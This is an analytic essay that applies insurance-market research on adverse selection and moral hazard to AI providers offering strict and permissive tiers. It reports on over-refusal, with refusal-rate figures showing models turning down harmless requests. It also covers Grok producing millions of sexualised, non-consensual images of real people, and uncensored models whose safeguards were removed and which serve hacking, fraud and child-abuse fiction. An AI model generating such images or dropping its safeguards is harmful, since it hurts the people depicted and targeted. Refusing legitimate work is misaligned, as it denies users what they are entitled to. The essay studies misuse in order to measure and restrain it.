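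Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, studied a change in the price of Harvard University's health plans. Harvard had paid most of the extra cost of its most generous plan. In 1995 it began contributing the same amount to every plan, and the generous plan's yearly price for a typical single employee rose from $555 to $1,152. Two unions delayed the new pricing for a year, and their members' enrolment in the generous plan hardly changed until the new pricing applied to them.

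The people who left were younger and healthier than those who stayed. Those who left at the end of 1995 had cost an average of $1,893 that year, while those who stayed had cost $2,648, or 40% more. The plan lost money and raised its premium, and its share of employees fell from about 20% in 1994 to 8% in 1996. Harvard and the insurer closed it in 1997, so the death spiral took three years.

Part of this sorting was by age, which explained much of the difference in costs. Harvard knew its employees' ages but charged everyone the same. An organisation that has information about risk but doesn't use it gets the same sorting as one without that information.

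### Where they did not

Long-term care insurance, which pays for services such as nursing homes, shows that people can have private knowledge of their risk without a positive correlation between risk and coverage. *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2006) found that older Americans with this insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than those without it. But people's own estimates of their chances helped predict who would enter one, even after controlling for the insurer's information, and people who thought they were at high risk were more likely to be insured.

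The explanation is that the insurance attracts both people who expect to need care and cautious people of the kind de Meza and Webb described. Finkelstein and McGarry found that people who used preventive health care or wore seat belts were both more likely to have the insurance and less likely to need it. Suppose that 100 buyers who expect to need care have a 30% chance of needing a nursing home, and 100 cautious buyers have a 10% chance. The buyers' average is 20%. If people without insurance also have a 20% chance, the test finds no difference in risk between people with and without insurance, even though half of the buyers are high-risk.

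Lower-risk people can also be more likely to buy insurance, a pattern called advantageous selection. Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008) studied Medigap, private insurance that covers costs left unpaid by Medicare, the American public health programme for older people. People with Medigap had medical costs about $4,000 lower than people without it who faced similar prices. Among people in equally good health, however, those with Medigap had costs about $2,000 higher. Both results can hold only if healthier people were more likely to buy Medigap. Differences in attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern, but cognitive ability, income, education and how far ahead people planned their finances all mattered a good deal. One possible reason is that people who find insurance confusing are less likely to buy it and also tend to be in worse health.

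### Why the results differ

In all of these markets, risk is only one reason for choosing more cover. *Econometrics of Insurance with Multidimensional Types* (2024) still describes the evidence on adverse selection as mixed, and notes that low-risk people may buy a lot of cover because they are averse to risk. Cohen and Einav (2006) measured that aversion using the deductibles chosen by more than 100,000 people. Sorting by risk is strong when an option appeals mainly to riskier people, as rising annuities do, and weak when low-risk people have other reasons to want it.

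The result can also depend on how cover is measured. Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen studied Danish car insurance in *The Importance of the Choice of Test for Finding Evidence of Asymmetric Information* and found a significant link between cover and claims when they measured cover relative to the premium, but not when they measured it in money.

Habit also weakens sorting. Only 15% of the Harvard plan's members left in the first year of the reform, and 39% left in the second. Handel (2013) studied a large American employer that made everyone choose from a new set of health plans. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even if price changes had made another one a much better deal. Handel estimated that this inertia cost the average employee about $2,000 a year but also reduced adverse selection. When he simulated a policy that helped employees choose better, healthy people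 left the generous plan, its premium rose, and the welfare loss from adverse selection doubled.

### Which conditions hold for a choice of AI strictness

Misusers have the kind of private knowledge that produces sorting. A new driver may need years to discover how risky he is, but someone planning a fraud knows from the start. The provider can also learn about its users, perhaps faster than a car insurer can, because it sees their requests, while the insurer sees only occasional accidents. The Israeli insurer lost some of the advantage of knowing its customers when those with claims moved away, and AI users can leave even more easily. Drivers with poor records also end up with different insurers from other drivers. Sloan, Robinson and Eldred argue that this sorting ensures that unsafe drivers can always find private insurance.

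Sorting also requires an option that is worth much more to risky people than to others, and the annuity results suggest checking each feature of a menu separately for this. A model's willingness to answer harmful requests resembles rising annuity payments, since it is worth most to the people the provider worries about. Speed, price and the length of documents the model can read are more like the size of an annuity, because nearly everyone values them. A fraudster gains nothing from a looser filter on sexual content, so on a menu like Google's, with a separate filter for each type of harm, misusers should be concentrated only among users who loosen the filter that covers what they want to do. A single switch that relaxed every filter would mix them with novelists and other innocent users.

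A feature can strongly attract risky people and still be chosen by only a minority of them, just as a tier with a high misuse rate can account for a small share of all misuse. Only 5% of the British buyers who had to purchase an annuity chose one with rising payments. Even if all of them had survived to the end of the study, they would have made up 6% of the survivors.

The condition that risk be the main reason for choosing the option clearly fails. Security testers and researchers strongly want the permissive tier but pose little danger, much like the cautious people who buy long-term care insurance. Skill could also affect who chooses a permissive model, as cognitive ability affects who buys Medigap. Running an open-weight model at home takes some technical knowledge, which many innocent hobbyists have and some petty criminals lack.

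Whether these groups could cancel out the sorting depends on how much more misusers want the permissive option than other users do. Insurance customers usually differ only modestly in risk, so modest differences in caution or wealth can offset those differences. Strict models may refuse misusers far more often than other users. If so, innocent users would need a very strong reason of their own to switch at the same rate.

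Inertia may work differently here than in Handel's study, because misusers run into more refusals, which remind them that they could switch. Suppose that, in the worked example, inertia keeps half of the innocent users who prefer the permissive tier from switching to it but has no effect on misusers. The permissive tier's misuse rate is then 5.8%. If the provider asked all its users to choose a tier, the rest of those innocent users would move to the permissive one, and its misuse rate would fall to 3%. In Handel's simulation, by contrast, sorting got worse when employees made better choices.

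The insurance studies found gaps of 20% in claims and 40% in medical costs, far smaller than the 73-fold difference in the worked example. If misuse followed the Israeli pattern, and misusers were 20% more likely than others to choose the permissive tier, that tier's misuse rate would be 0.12%, compared with 0.10% in the strict tier. The real gap could be far from both 20% and 73-fold. Misusers and innocent users differ more sharply than good and bad drivers do, which makes a large gap more likely, but the 73-fold figure is based on invented refusal rates and the assumption that people switch whenever they would benefit.

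### A regression a provider could run

A provider could settle much of this with its own records. For each user who had access to both tiers on the same terms, it would estimate:

P = 1 if a + Xβ + ε > 0

M = 1 if b + Xγ + η > 0

P is 1 if the user chose the permissive tier, M is 1 if the user turned out to misuse the model, and X is what the provider knew when the user chose, such as the user's country, account type and any earlier violations. As in the French study, a positive correlation between ε and η would mean that users of the permissive tier are riskier than the provider's information suggests.

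A single equation gives an answer that is easier to read:

log odds of M = b + θP + Xγ

The odds of misuse in a tier are the number of misusers divided by the number of other users, and e^θ is the odds in the permissive tier divided by the odds in the strict tier. In the worked example without X, θ is about 4.3, so the odds are 75 times as high in the permissive tier.

The provider should run the equation with and without X. Leaving X out shows whether the permissive tier has more misusers per user, for whatever reason. Including it shows whether users know something the provider doesn't. At Harvard, the gap was larger without X, because age accounted for much of it. An AI provider that found the same pattern could act on information it already had.

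X must not include anything that happened after the user chose a tier. If the permissive tier attracts misusers and the provider then flags their accounts, adjusting for those flags would hide the difference the provider is looking for.

Measuring M is the hardest part, because an AI provider has no equivalent of insurance claims. It could use an automatic detector to count suspicious users, but the detector's mistakes can create a false difference between the tiers. Suppose there were no misusers at all in the worked example, and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of people with legitimate dual-use work, such as security testers, and 1% of ordinary users. It would flag 5.6% of the permissive tier and 1.4% of the strict one. The provider would see a fourfold difference and might conclude that misusers preferred the permissive tier, when that tier only had a larger share of people with legitimate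 dual-use work.

Human reviewers could check a random sample of accounts from each tier, ideally without knowing which tier an account came from. They would need to judge users' requests, not the model's answers, since the strict model refuses more. This follows Cohen's approach of counting only accidents that both groups could claim for. Misusers may still be easier to recognise in the permissive tier, because someone who gives up after one refusal in the strict tier might make twenty requests in the permissive one. Reviewing only each user's first few requests would reduce that problem.

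The samples would also have to be large. In the worked example, reviewing 1,000 accounts in each tier would turn up about 30 misusers in the permissive tier and probably none in the strict one. That would be enough to show a big difference but not to measure its size. Reviewers would have to check about 100,000 accounts in the strict tier to find even 40 misusers. If sorting were as weak as among Israeli drivers, the permissive tier would have about 23 misusers instead of the 20 expected by chance, and even a perfect review of every account couldn't distinguish that sorting from chance.

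*Testing for Asymmetric Information Using Unused Observables in Insurance Markets*, by Finkelstein and Poterba, describes a second test the provider could use. The test looks for a trait that the insurer doesn't use to set prices but that predicts both how much insurance people want and how much they later claim. Differences in taste, such as how cautious people are, don't distort this test as they do the correlation test. If an AI provider had not used earlier fraud reports on payment cards to decide who got access, it could check whether users with such reports were more likely both to choose the permissive tier and to misuse it.

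Even an accurate estimate of θ would not show how much harm the menu causes, because that depends on what misusers would have done without the menu. In *The Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf similarly prove that the cost of adverse selection in insurance can't be calculated from how strongly a market appears to be sorted.

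## Does a permissive option attract misuse or create it?

Suppose a provider runs the regression and finds that users of its permissive tier are five times as likely to be misusers as users of its strict tier. Misusers may have chosen the permissive tier (adverse selection), or access to it may have led some users to misuse it (moral hazard). Misusers could also be equally common in both tiers, with the provider hearing about more of them in the permissive tier because they get what they ask for there.

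In the invented example below, each tier has 10,000 users, and all three explanations give the provider the same figures.

| Explanation | Tier | Arrived with a harmful plan | Formed one later | Tried to misuse the model | Known to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Strict | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Sorting | Permissive | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Temptation | Strict | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
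| Temptation | Permissive | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Success | Strict | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Success | Permissive | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under the sorting and temptation explanations, the provider detects every attempt, including those its model refuses. Under the success explanation, it learns of misuse only when a victim complains, and the strict model has stopped 80 of its 100 misusers. The provider sees only the table's last column, so it estimates θ at about 1.6 whichever explanation is true.

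A provider can check the success explanation by counting attempts at misuse instead of complaints. If the explanation is right, the provider will find 100 misusers in each tier. The permissive tier would still do more harm, because 80 more of its misusers would get the help they wanted. A count alone can't show whether the permissive tier attracted people who already intended misuse or tempted others into it.

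### An experiment with loans

Lenders face the same problem. Borrowers who accept a high interest rate may default more often because most of them were risky to begin with, or because the rate itself gives them less reason to repay. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated these effects by lowering some borrowers' rates after they had agreed to a higher one.

They worked with a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. It wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen rate. Of the 5,028 who applied, 4,348 got a loan. The loan officer learned the final rate only after approving the application, and for 41% of borrowers it was lower than the rate in the letter. A randomly chosen 47% of borrowers also learned, once the paperwork was complete, that they would keep their rate on further loans for a year if they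 repaid on time.

Any difference in repayment came from selection when borrowers had accepted different rates but ended up with the same terms, and from moral hazard when they had accepted the same rate but ended up with different terms.

The evidence for moral hazard was stronger. The promise of cheap future loans cut default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure, although a lower rate on the current loan had little clear effect. Borrowers who had accepted a higher rate defaulted more on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

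Selection may still have been substantial. Karlan and Zinman estimate that each extra percentage point in the offered monthly rate raised the chance of a loan going to collection by 0.7 points. The average discount in the experiment was 3.5 points, and a difference that large in the offered rate would raise the chance by about 2.5 points, as much as the promise of cheap future loans lowered it. But the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The borrowers had also all repaid this lender before, so many of the worst risks were already gone. The lender also wrote to 3,000 strangers, but only one borrowed.

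### Choosing an option because of how one will respond to it

Selection and moral hazard can also work together, when people choose an option because they expect it to change what they do. In *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues looked for this among about 4,000 unionised workers at Alcoa, an American aluminium producer. In 2004 Alcoa began introducing health plans that made employees pay more of their own costs. It could switch each of 28 unions to the new plans only when that union's contract expired, so workers whose contracts expired later served as a comparison group.

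The study describes each worker's yearly medical spending, m, in a simplified form as

m = λ + ω(1 − c)

where λ is what the worker would spend without insurance, c is the share of each bill that the worker pays, and ω is the extra that the worker would spend if insurance paid for everything. Someone with a chronic illness has a high λ. Someone who sees a doctor about every sore throat, but only when the visit is free, has a high ω.

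Workers differed greatly in ω. Einav and colleagues estimated that moving from a plan with no deductible to one with a high deductible would cut annual spending by $48 for the median worker but by more than $1,000 for one worker in ten. Workers at the 90th percentile of ω were also 23 percentage points less likely to choose the high-deductible plan than those at the 10th. The same comparison for expected health costs gave a difference of 24 points, so workers' response to insurance affected their choice about as much as their health did. These figures depend on a detailed model of how workers choose, because the direct comparison between unions was too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

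An experiment that assigned plans at random would therefore have overstated how much Alcoa would save by letting workers choose the high-deductible plan. Moving random workers to that plan would have saved about $350 each. Moving only the 10% most willing to switch would have saved about $130 each, because the workers most willing to switch were those who would cut back least on medical care.

For an AI model, λ would be the misuse a person attempts with the strict tier, and ω the extra misuse the same person attempts with the permissive one. A man who knows he would harass his former partner if it took only one request might choose the permissive tier for that reason. If many users are like him, an experiment that gave the permissive model to random users would understate how much it increases misuse among the people who choose it.

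### An experiment with refusals

A provider could adapt the loan experiment by randomising both the strictness it offers and the strictness it delivers. It would invite some users to try a model that rarely refuses and others to try one that refuses as often as usual. After users accepted, it would give a random half of each group the other model and tell them about the switch, because people who still expected a refusal might never try a harmful request. The table gives invented figures for the number of users per 1,000 who make at least one harmful request.

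| Offer accepted | Given strict model | Given permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 5 |
| Permissive | 8 | 20 |

A provider that simply compared its two tiers would see 20 against 2, a gap of 18. Writing A(offer, model) for the number in each cell, the experiment splits that gap:

Sorting: A(permissive, strict) − A(strict, strict) = 8 − 2 = 6

Temptation among people who chose the permissive tier: A(permissive, permissive) − A(permissive, strict) = 20 − 8 = 12

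Temptation among people who chose the strict tier: A(strict, permissive) − A(strict, strict) = 5 − 2 = 3

People who wanted the permissive model are four times as likely to be tempted into misuse by it as people who didn't want it. Einav and colleagues found a corresponding difference in health insurance.

To measure success, the provider would also record which requests the model answered. Suppose each misuser makes one harmful request, which the strict model answers one time in ten and the permissive model eight times in ten. The strict tier then has 0.2 successful misusers per 1,000 users and the permissive tier has 16. That is eighty times as many, although only ten times as many people on the permissive tier attempt misuse.

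The experiment should count users, not requests, because a user who is refused may rephrase the request many times. At the rates in the table, about 2,200 users per cell would give the provider a four-in-five chance of detecting the sorting effect. If misuse were ten times rarer, the provider would need about 22,000 per cell.

The ethical problem is that the experiment could harm people who never agreed to take part. The South African lender never raised a rate, so its surprises could only help borrowers. A user who accepted a strict model may be pleased to get a permissive one, but the purpose of giving it to him is to find out whether he will misuse it. A provider should leave that cell out. The other three cells still split the gap into 6 and 12, and only people who chose the permissive model receive it.

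Some of those people will still get harmful answers. That is easier to defend if the permissive tier already exists, because the experiment then only takes it away from some users. If the tier is new, the provider could record harmful requests without answering them. After people accepted the permissive offer, it would tell a random half that their model refuses little and the rest that theirs has the usual refusals. Both groups would get the same model, which declines every harmful request. The provider would compare how many people in each group make a first harmful request, because the refusal would affect what they try next. This version would miss people who grow bolder after getting a harmful answer.

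It also requires lying to users, including security testers who signed up to get work done. The provider could instead warn everyone in advance that strictness may vary and that it records requests, but careful misusers would then hold back. Either way, the provider would collect sensitive records of ambiguous requests, so it should remove names before analysing them.

A provider about to launch a permissive tier could test this without deceiving users by opening the tier in different regions on different dates, much as Alcoa had to do because of its union contracts. It would then count misuse attempts across both tiers in each region. Sorting only moves attempts from one tier to the other, so the total would rise only if the new tier tempted existing users to attempt misuse or attracted new users who did.

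### The Grok image-editing episode

At the end of 2025, a permissive feature reached a very large group of existing users all at once. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that anyone can tag in a public conversation, and it posts its reply, including any image, in the same thread. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X gave its users a feature for altering photos of real people. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in photos.

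*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold rise. The totals came from a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

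The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, judged 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 to be sexualised. From this it estimated that about 3 million of the full 4.6 million images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in all, although sampling error alone could make that estimate a fifth too high or too low.

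These figures only approximate misuse, because the Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself, and a classifier can't detect whether the person in a photo agreed to the edit. The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline, because requests to undress people had been growing throughout December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

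None of these counts shows how many requesters were new to X, but X already had more than enough users to produce the rise. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from the week around Musk's post and found that 8,500 users had requested them, about 2.4 images each. At that rate, 4.4 million images would take 1.9 million users, and probably fewer, because the sample would have missed some of each user's images. X had 125 million daily users on mobile devices alone on 7 January, according to Similarweb figures reported by 9to5Mac.

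Grok's separate app did attract new users, growing from about 47 million monthly users in December to 60 million in January, or 29%, according to AIgazine, which also cites Similarweb. Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged just as news of the undressed images broke. If the number of people using Grok on X had also grown by 29%, and the newcomers had requested images at the old rate, they would account for about 90,000 of the 4.1 million extra images, or 2%. People who joined specifically to make undressed images of others could account for more. But the app had been growing for months, and the counts exclude images its users made in private.

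Over a longer period, Grok's permissiveness may have drawn users who prefer fewer limits. Former employees told the Washington Post that xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material as part of a push for users (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*). Two former employees also said that more than half of Grok's traffic involves adult content, according to Herald Business, although such material is not in itself misuse.

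So most of the rise in January probably came from people already on X. Some of them may have wanted such images for years but found them too much trouble to make. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that a user once had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image privately and then post it somewhere else. Grok reduced this to a single public reply. Other users may never have considered making such images until they saw the trend.

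Part of the rise could also be misuse that was previously hidden, because nobody counts the images that people make privately with "nudifier" apps. Users moving from other public sites are unlikely to explain the rise. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than images, but Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour on one day in early January, according to a researcher's count in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

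### What changed after the restrictions

X limited image generation on the site to paying users on 8 or 9 January. About a week later, it said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app and website.

The effects of the paywall, which limited who could request images, are hard to separate from those of the later rule on what Grok would produce. If X had left a few months between them, it might have been possible to tell how much misuse came from people who would not pay or give their card details. AI Forensics found that paying users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the end of December to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. A paywall would reduce the number of images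 but not necessarily the share that were sexual, so Grok had probably begun to refuse more requests before X announced the stricter rule. Paying users may also have been more cautious because X could identify them more easily.

Some misuse continued. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user asked for an intimate image of what appeared to be a real person and got one. The share falls to 2.94% if the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person shown are excluded. The researchers could not confirm consent in any of the cases. One person made the final decision on each conversation, to spare others from seeing the material.

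The fall from about half to 3% overstates the change, because minimal attire is a much broader category than intimate images made without consent. The 3% also includes only requests that Grok carried out, so it would be low even if people had kept asking as often as before and Grok had refused most of them. It is weak evidence about whether the restrictions changed what users wanted.

The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, who were 4.2% of the people requesting images. Among them, 170 repeat users made 56.2% of the requests, and nine of them made 20.3%. The repeat users look more like people with a settled aim, while the other 669 look more like people who took an opportunity. But this was only a sample of Grok's conversations, so a user who appears once may have made many more requests.

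### Watching the tier or restricting it

In the invented experiment, 20 in every 1,000 users of the permissive tier attempt misuse. If the provider closed the tier, 12 of them would lose interest and 8 would still want harmful help. If all 20 had arrived with a plan, none would lose interest, and closing the tier would make them harder to find, since one in 50 users there is a misuser, compared with one in 500 in the strict tier. Sorting is therefore a reason to watch the permissive tier, while temptation is a reason to restrict it, which the provider can do without closing it. For example, Grok could have kept its photo editor and refused only to undress people.

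Monitoring users can also help when people choose the permissive tier because of how they expect to use it. Einav and colleagues point out that, in that case, insurers' tools against moral hazard may also reduce adverse selection. The man who might harass his former partner has less reason to choose a permissive tier if he knows the provider will notice.

Restrictions may do little to stop people who are already committed to misuse. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making intimate images without consent, which found that a new US regulation did not suppress the activity. Members of such forums sought out this material, whereas many X users came across it in their feeds. The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The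 ban may show whether casual users are easier to stop.

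## What are permissive AI models used for?

Grok posted its images in public, where researchers could count them. Most other permissive models leave no such record. Someone who runs an uncensored model at home sends nothing to a provider, and the companies that own AI models guard their usage data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent usage reports from two of these companies don't mention erotic content, although plenty of other evidence shows that people use chatbots for it.

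Researchers have therefore studied what they can see from outside: the uncensored models that people share, the applications built on them, and computers whose owners have left a model open to the internet. This evidence shows that some people build criminal tools on permissive models and that many use such models for role-play, but it gives little idea of how many users misuse them.

### Counting the models

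Many uncensored models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for terms such as "uncensored" and "unrestricted" and found 8,608 repositories, or model download pages. Tests suggest that the modifications work: 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The difference of 61 percentage points is close to the 60 points that the worked example assumes for misusers. But the test requests were artificial, and the unmodified models were not the commercial ones that most people would switch from.

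Other studies count uncensored models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced how 17,104 models descend from one another and classed 11,598 of them as uncensored. These include models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has over 19 million downloads. Developers use such models as a base for further training, so most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with avoiding refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted only models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, so a count of repositories includes many models several times over.

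Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 repositories is also imprecise. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the repositories may hold models that their makers built for games and never meant to uncensor.

Download counts don't measure the number of users either. Sokhansanj explains that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and that someone who runs a model on new cloud machines may download it repeatedly. But a website with thousands of users may need only a single download.

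### Applications built on uncensored models

Applications give a better idea of what people want the models for. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing programs 16%. Only 92 (6%) were for erotic role-play or stories, and nine were dedicated malware generators.

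An AI classifier labelled 411 of the applications (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It labelled the other 1,232 (75%) ambiguous, because they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. No application counted as harmless, so the ambiguous group may contain many ordinary programs whose makers were tired of false refusals.

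The malicious group is hard to interpret too. There were only 266 cybersecurity tools and malware generators in total, so at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications do something else. Some could be fraud tools, but the last part of the definition might also cover a chatbot that writes explicit stories for adults. A tool designed for hacking could also belong to a professional security tester.

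Nobody checked the classifier's labels against human judgement, and modest errors would greatly change the estimated share of malicious applications. Suppose the classifier recognised 90% of the malicious applications but also mislabelled 10% of the rest as malicious. The true malicious share would be 19%. If it mislabelled 20% of the rest, the true share would be only 7%. The classifier could also have undercounted malicious applications, since a criminal can describe a tool as educational.

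Lin and colleagues identified 188 web applications through seven directories of AI tools and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. Those applications offered erotic role-play and storytelling, uncensored chat, help with hacking, and malicious code. Another 229 applications on GitHub mostly offered uncensored chat. The researchers count erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, alongside hacking and malicious code. Much of the erotic material is legal fiction for adults, but some of it depicted the sexual abuse of children.

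Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. The listings show that criminals seek out these models, and experienced members taught newcomers how to build their own substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. Even on these forums, erotic role-play was one of the main uses, along with hacking and writing malicious code.

None of these counts is weighted by how many people use each application. Muah.AI, a companion service on Lin and colleagues' list, reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. The applications that 10a Labs found have an average of seven stars each, which are bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. One role-play website could easily have more users than hundreds of malicious GitHub projects combined, though a criminal tool can do a great deal of damage with only one user.

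### A company that sells permissive models

Venice.ai serves several of these groups. According to 10a Labs, it offers 144 models, including both uncensored models and mainstream ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Venice commissioned an uncensored version of an open-weight model made by the French company Mistral. This version reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests.

10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use Venice's service or this model. They include chatbots, coding assistants, cybersecurity tools and at least one copy of WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals. Venice also has an uncensored model for role-play, which costs two and a half times as much per word of input as its general uncensored model. The higher price suggests that role-play customers are valuable to Venice, but neither the price nor the GitHub projects show what share of Venice's customers misuse the service.

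### Models left open to the internet

Some people run open-weight models on their own computers with a program called Ollama, and anyone on the internet can reach some of those computers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search with Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 such computers. At least 201 of them, about one in 900, had standard instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could read the instructions on only some of the computers.

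Researchers on the same project could see the system prompts (standing instructions from whoever set up the model) for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. This widely repeated figure amounts to about 1.9% of all the models observed, although there may be more harmful prompts among the three-quarters that the researchers couldn't see. The potential harms included hacking, harassment, scams, theft of personal data and child sexual abuse material, according to Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*.

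A system prompt shows how someone set up a model, but not what people asked it. Most of these hosts ran ordinary versions of well-known models such as Llama, so the 7.5% describes open-weight models in general, not uncensored ones. A careful criminal would be unlikely to leave a computer open to strangers, but criminals could use other people's exposed computers for spam or phishing at no cost, and the owners' system prompts would not show it.

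UpGuard (2025), a security company, gathered more direct evidence of actual use by studying servers that exposed users' messages. In March 2025 it found 117 servers running a program called llama.cpp that let anyone read the latest prompt. On 50 of them the prompt was a standard test question about physics, and 44 showed nothing. Only three had prompts long enough to suggest regular use, and all three ran chatbots for erotic role-play.

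UpGuard recorded the messages on two of these chatbots every minute for a day and collected 952 different ones across 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios (4.6%) involved sexual content about fictional children. This is direct evidence of serious misuse on permissive models, though most of the other scenarios were apparently fiction about adults. The data cover only one day on two chatbots, and UpGuard didn't count users, so the five scenarios could have come from anywhere between one and five people.

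### Role-play, programming and price

A much larger dataset comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to hundreds of models from many companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its traffic, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming another 15% to 20%. By contrast, programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens that Anthropic's Claude models handled.

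The study's other figures allow a rough comparison with proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens in late 2025, and proprietary models handled 42% of role-play tokens. If role-play made up 52% of open-weight use, it made up about 19% of proprietary use. Role-play was thus a larger share of open-weight use, but proprietary models still handled a large part of all role-play.

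Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract role-play because they often have fewer content filters. That is plausible, but price could also explain some of it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. Role-play can involve long conversations, so hobbyists who pay per token have a strong reason to choose a cheap model, regardless of what it refuses.

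Open-weight models aren't always more permissive than proprietary ones. *RefusalBench* tests models on questions about biology. Among nine models that reliably refused clearly dangerous questions, the share of harmless questions refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20, a proprietary model, to 91% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight one. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 models OpenRouter offered in October 2025. The OpenRouter figures are therefore evidence about cheaper and sometimes more permissive models, but provide very little evidence about uncensored ones.

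Much role-play contains no sexual material. Of the role-play tokens on OpenRouter, nearly 60% fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. These figures cover proprietary and open-weight models together. The classifier used only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so it would miss a story that turned sexual later. The data also came only from customers who had agreed to share their prompts in return for a discount, and people misusing the models had reason to decline.

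People also look for similar material on mainstream services. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied the community around Character.AI, a popular service where users create and talk to fictional characters. The users wanted romantic and sexual role-play, and many of the characters they created were for intimate scenarios with a power imbalance and sometimes explicit violence. Someone who leaves such a service for an uncensored model may want the same fiction with fewer interruptions.

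In the worked example, a large group who wanted privacy or adult fiction lowered the permissive tier's misuse rate without changing the number of misusers in it. The evidence on role-play suggests that this group is also large in practice. It may even be the largest group on some permissive services. If so, most users of those services would not be misusers, even if misusers strongly preferred such services.

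### How much people dislike refusals

Studies of user preferences also suggest that demand for permissive models extends well beyond misusers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Pasch used a classifier to find refusals made for ethical reasons.

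| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal because of a technical limitation | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time. Some of the penalty could be because the models that refuse most are worse in other ways, or because refusals are short. Pasch adjusted for the model and for the length and relevance of the answer, and still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points.

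Most of the refused prompts didn't look dangerous. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects categories such as violence and illegal activity, flagged only 30% of them. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool may have missed some harmful requests, but many of these refusals were probably mistaken.

Users were slightly more tolerant of refusals when the tool had flagged their prompt. Refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% on other prompts. Pasch suggests that people accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly inappropriate. But the other model was probably also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, which would give the user little reason to prefer either response. Ties were more common for flagged prompts, which fits this explanation.

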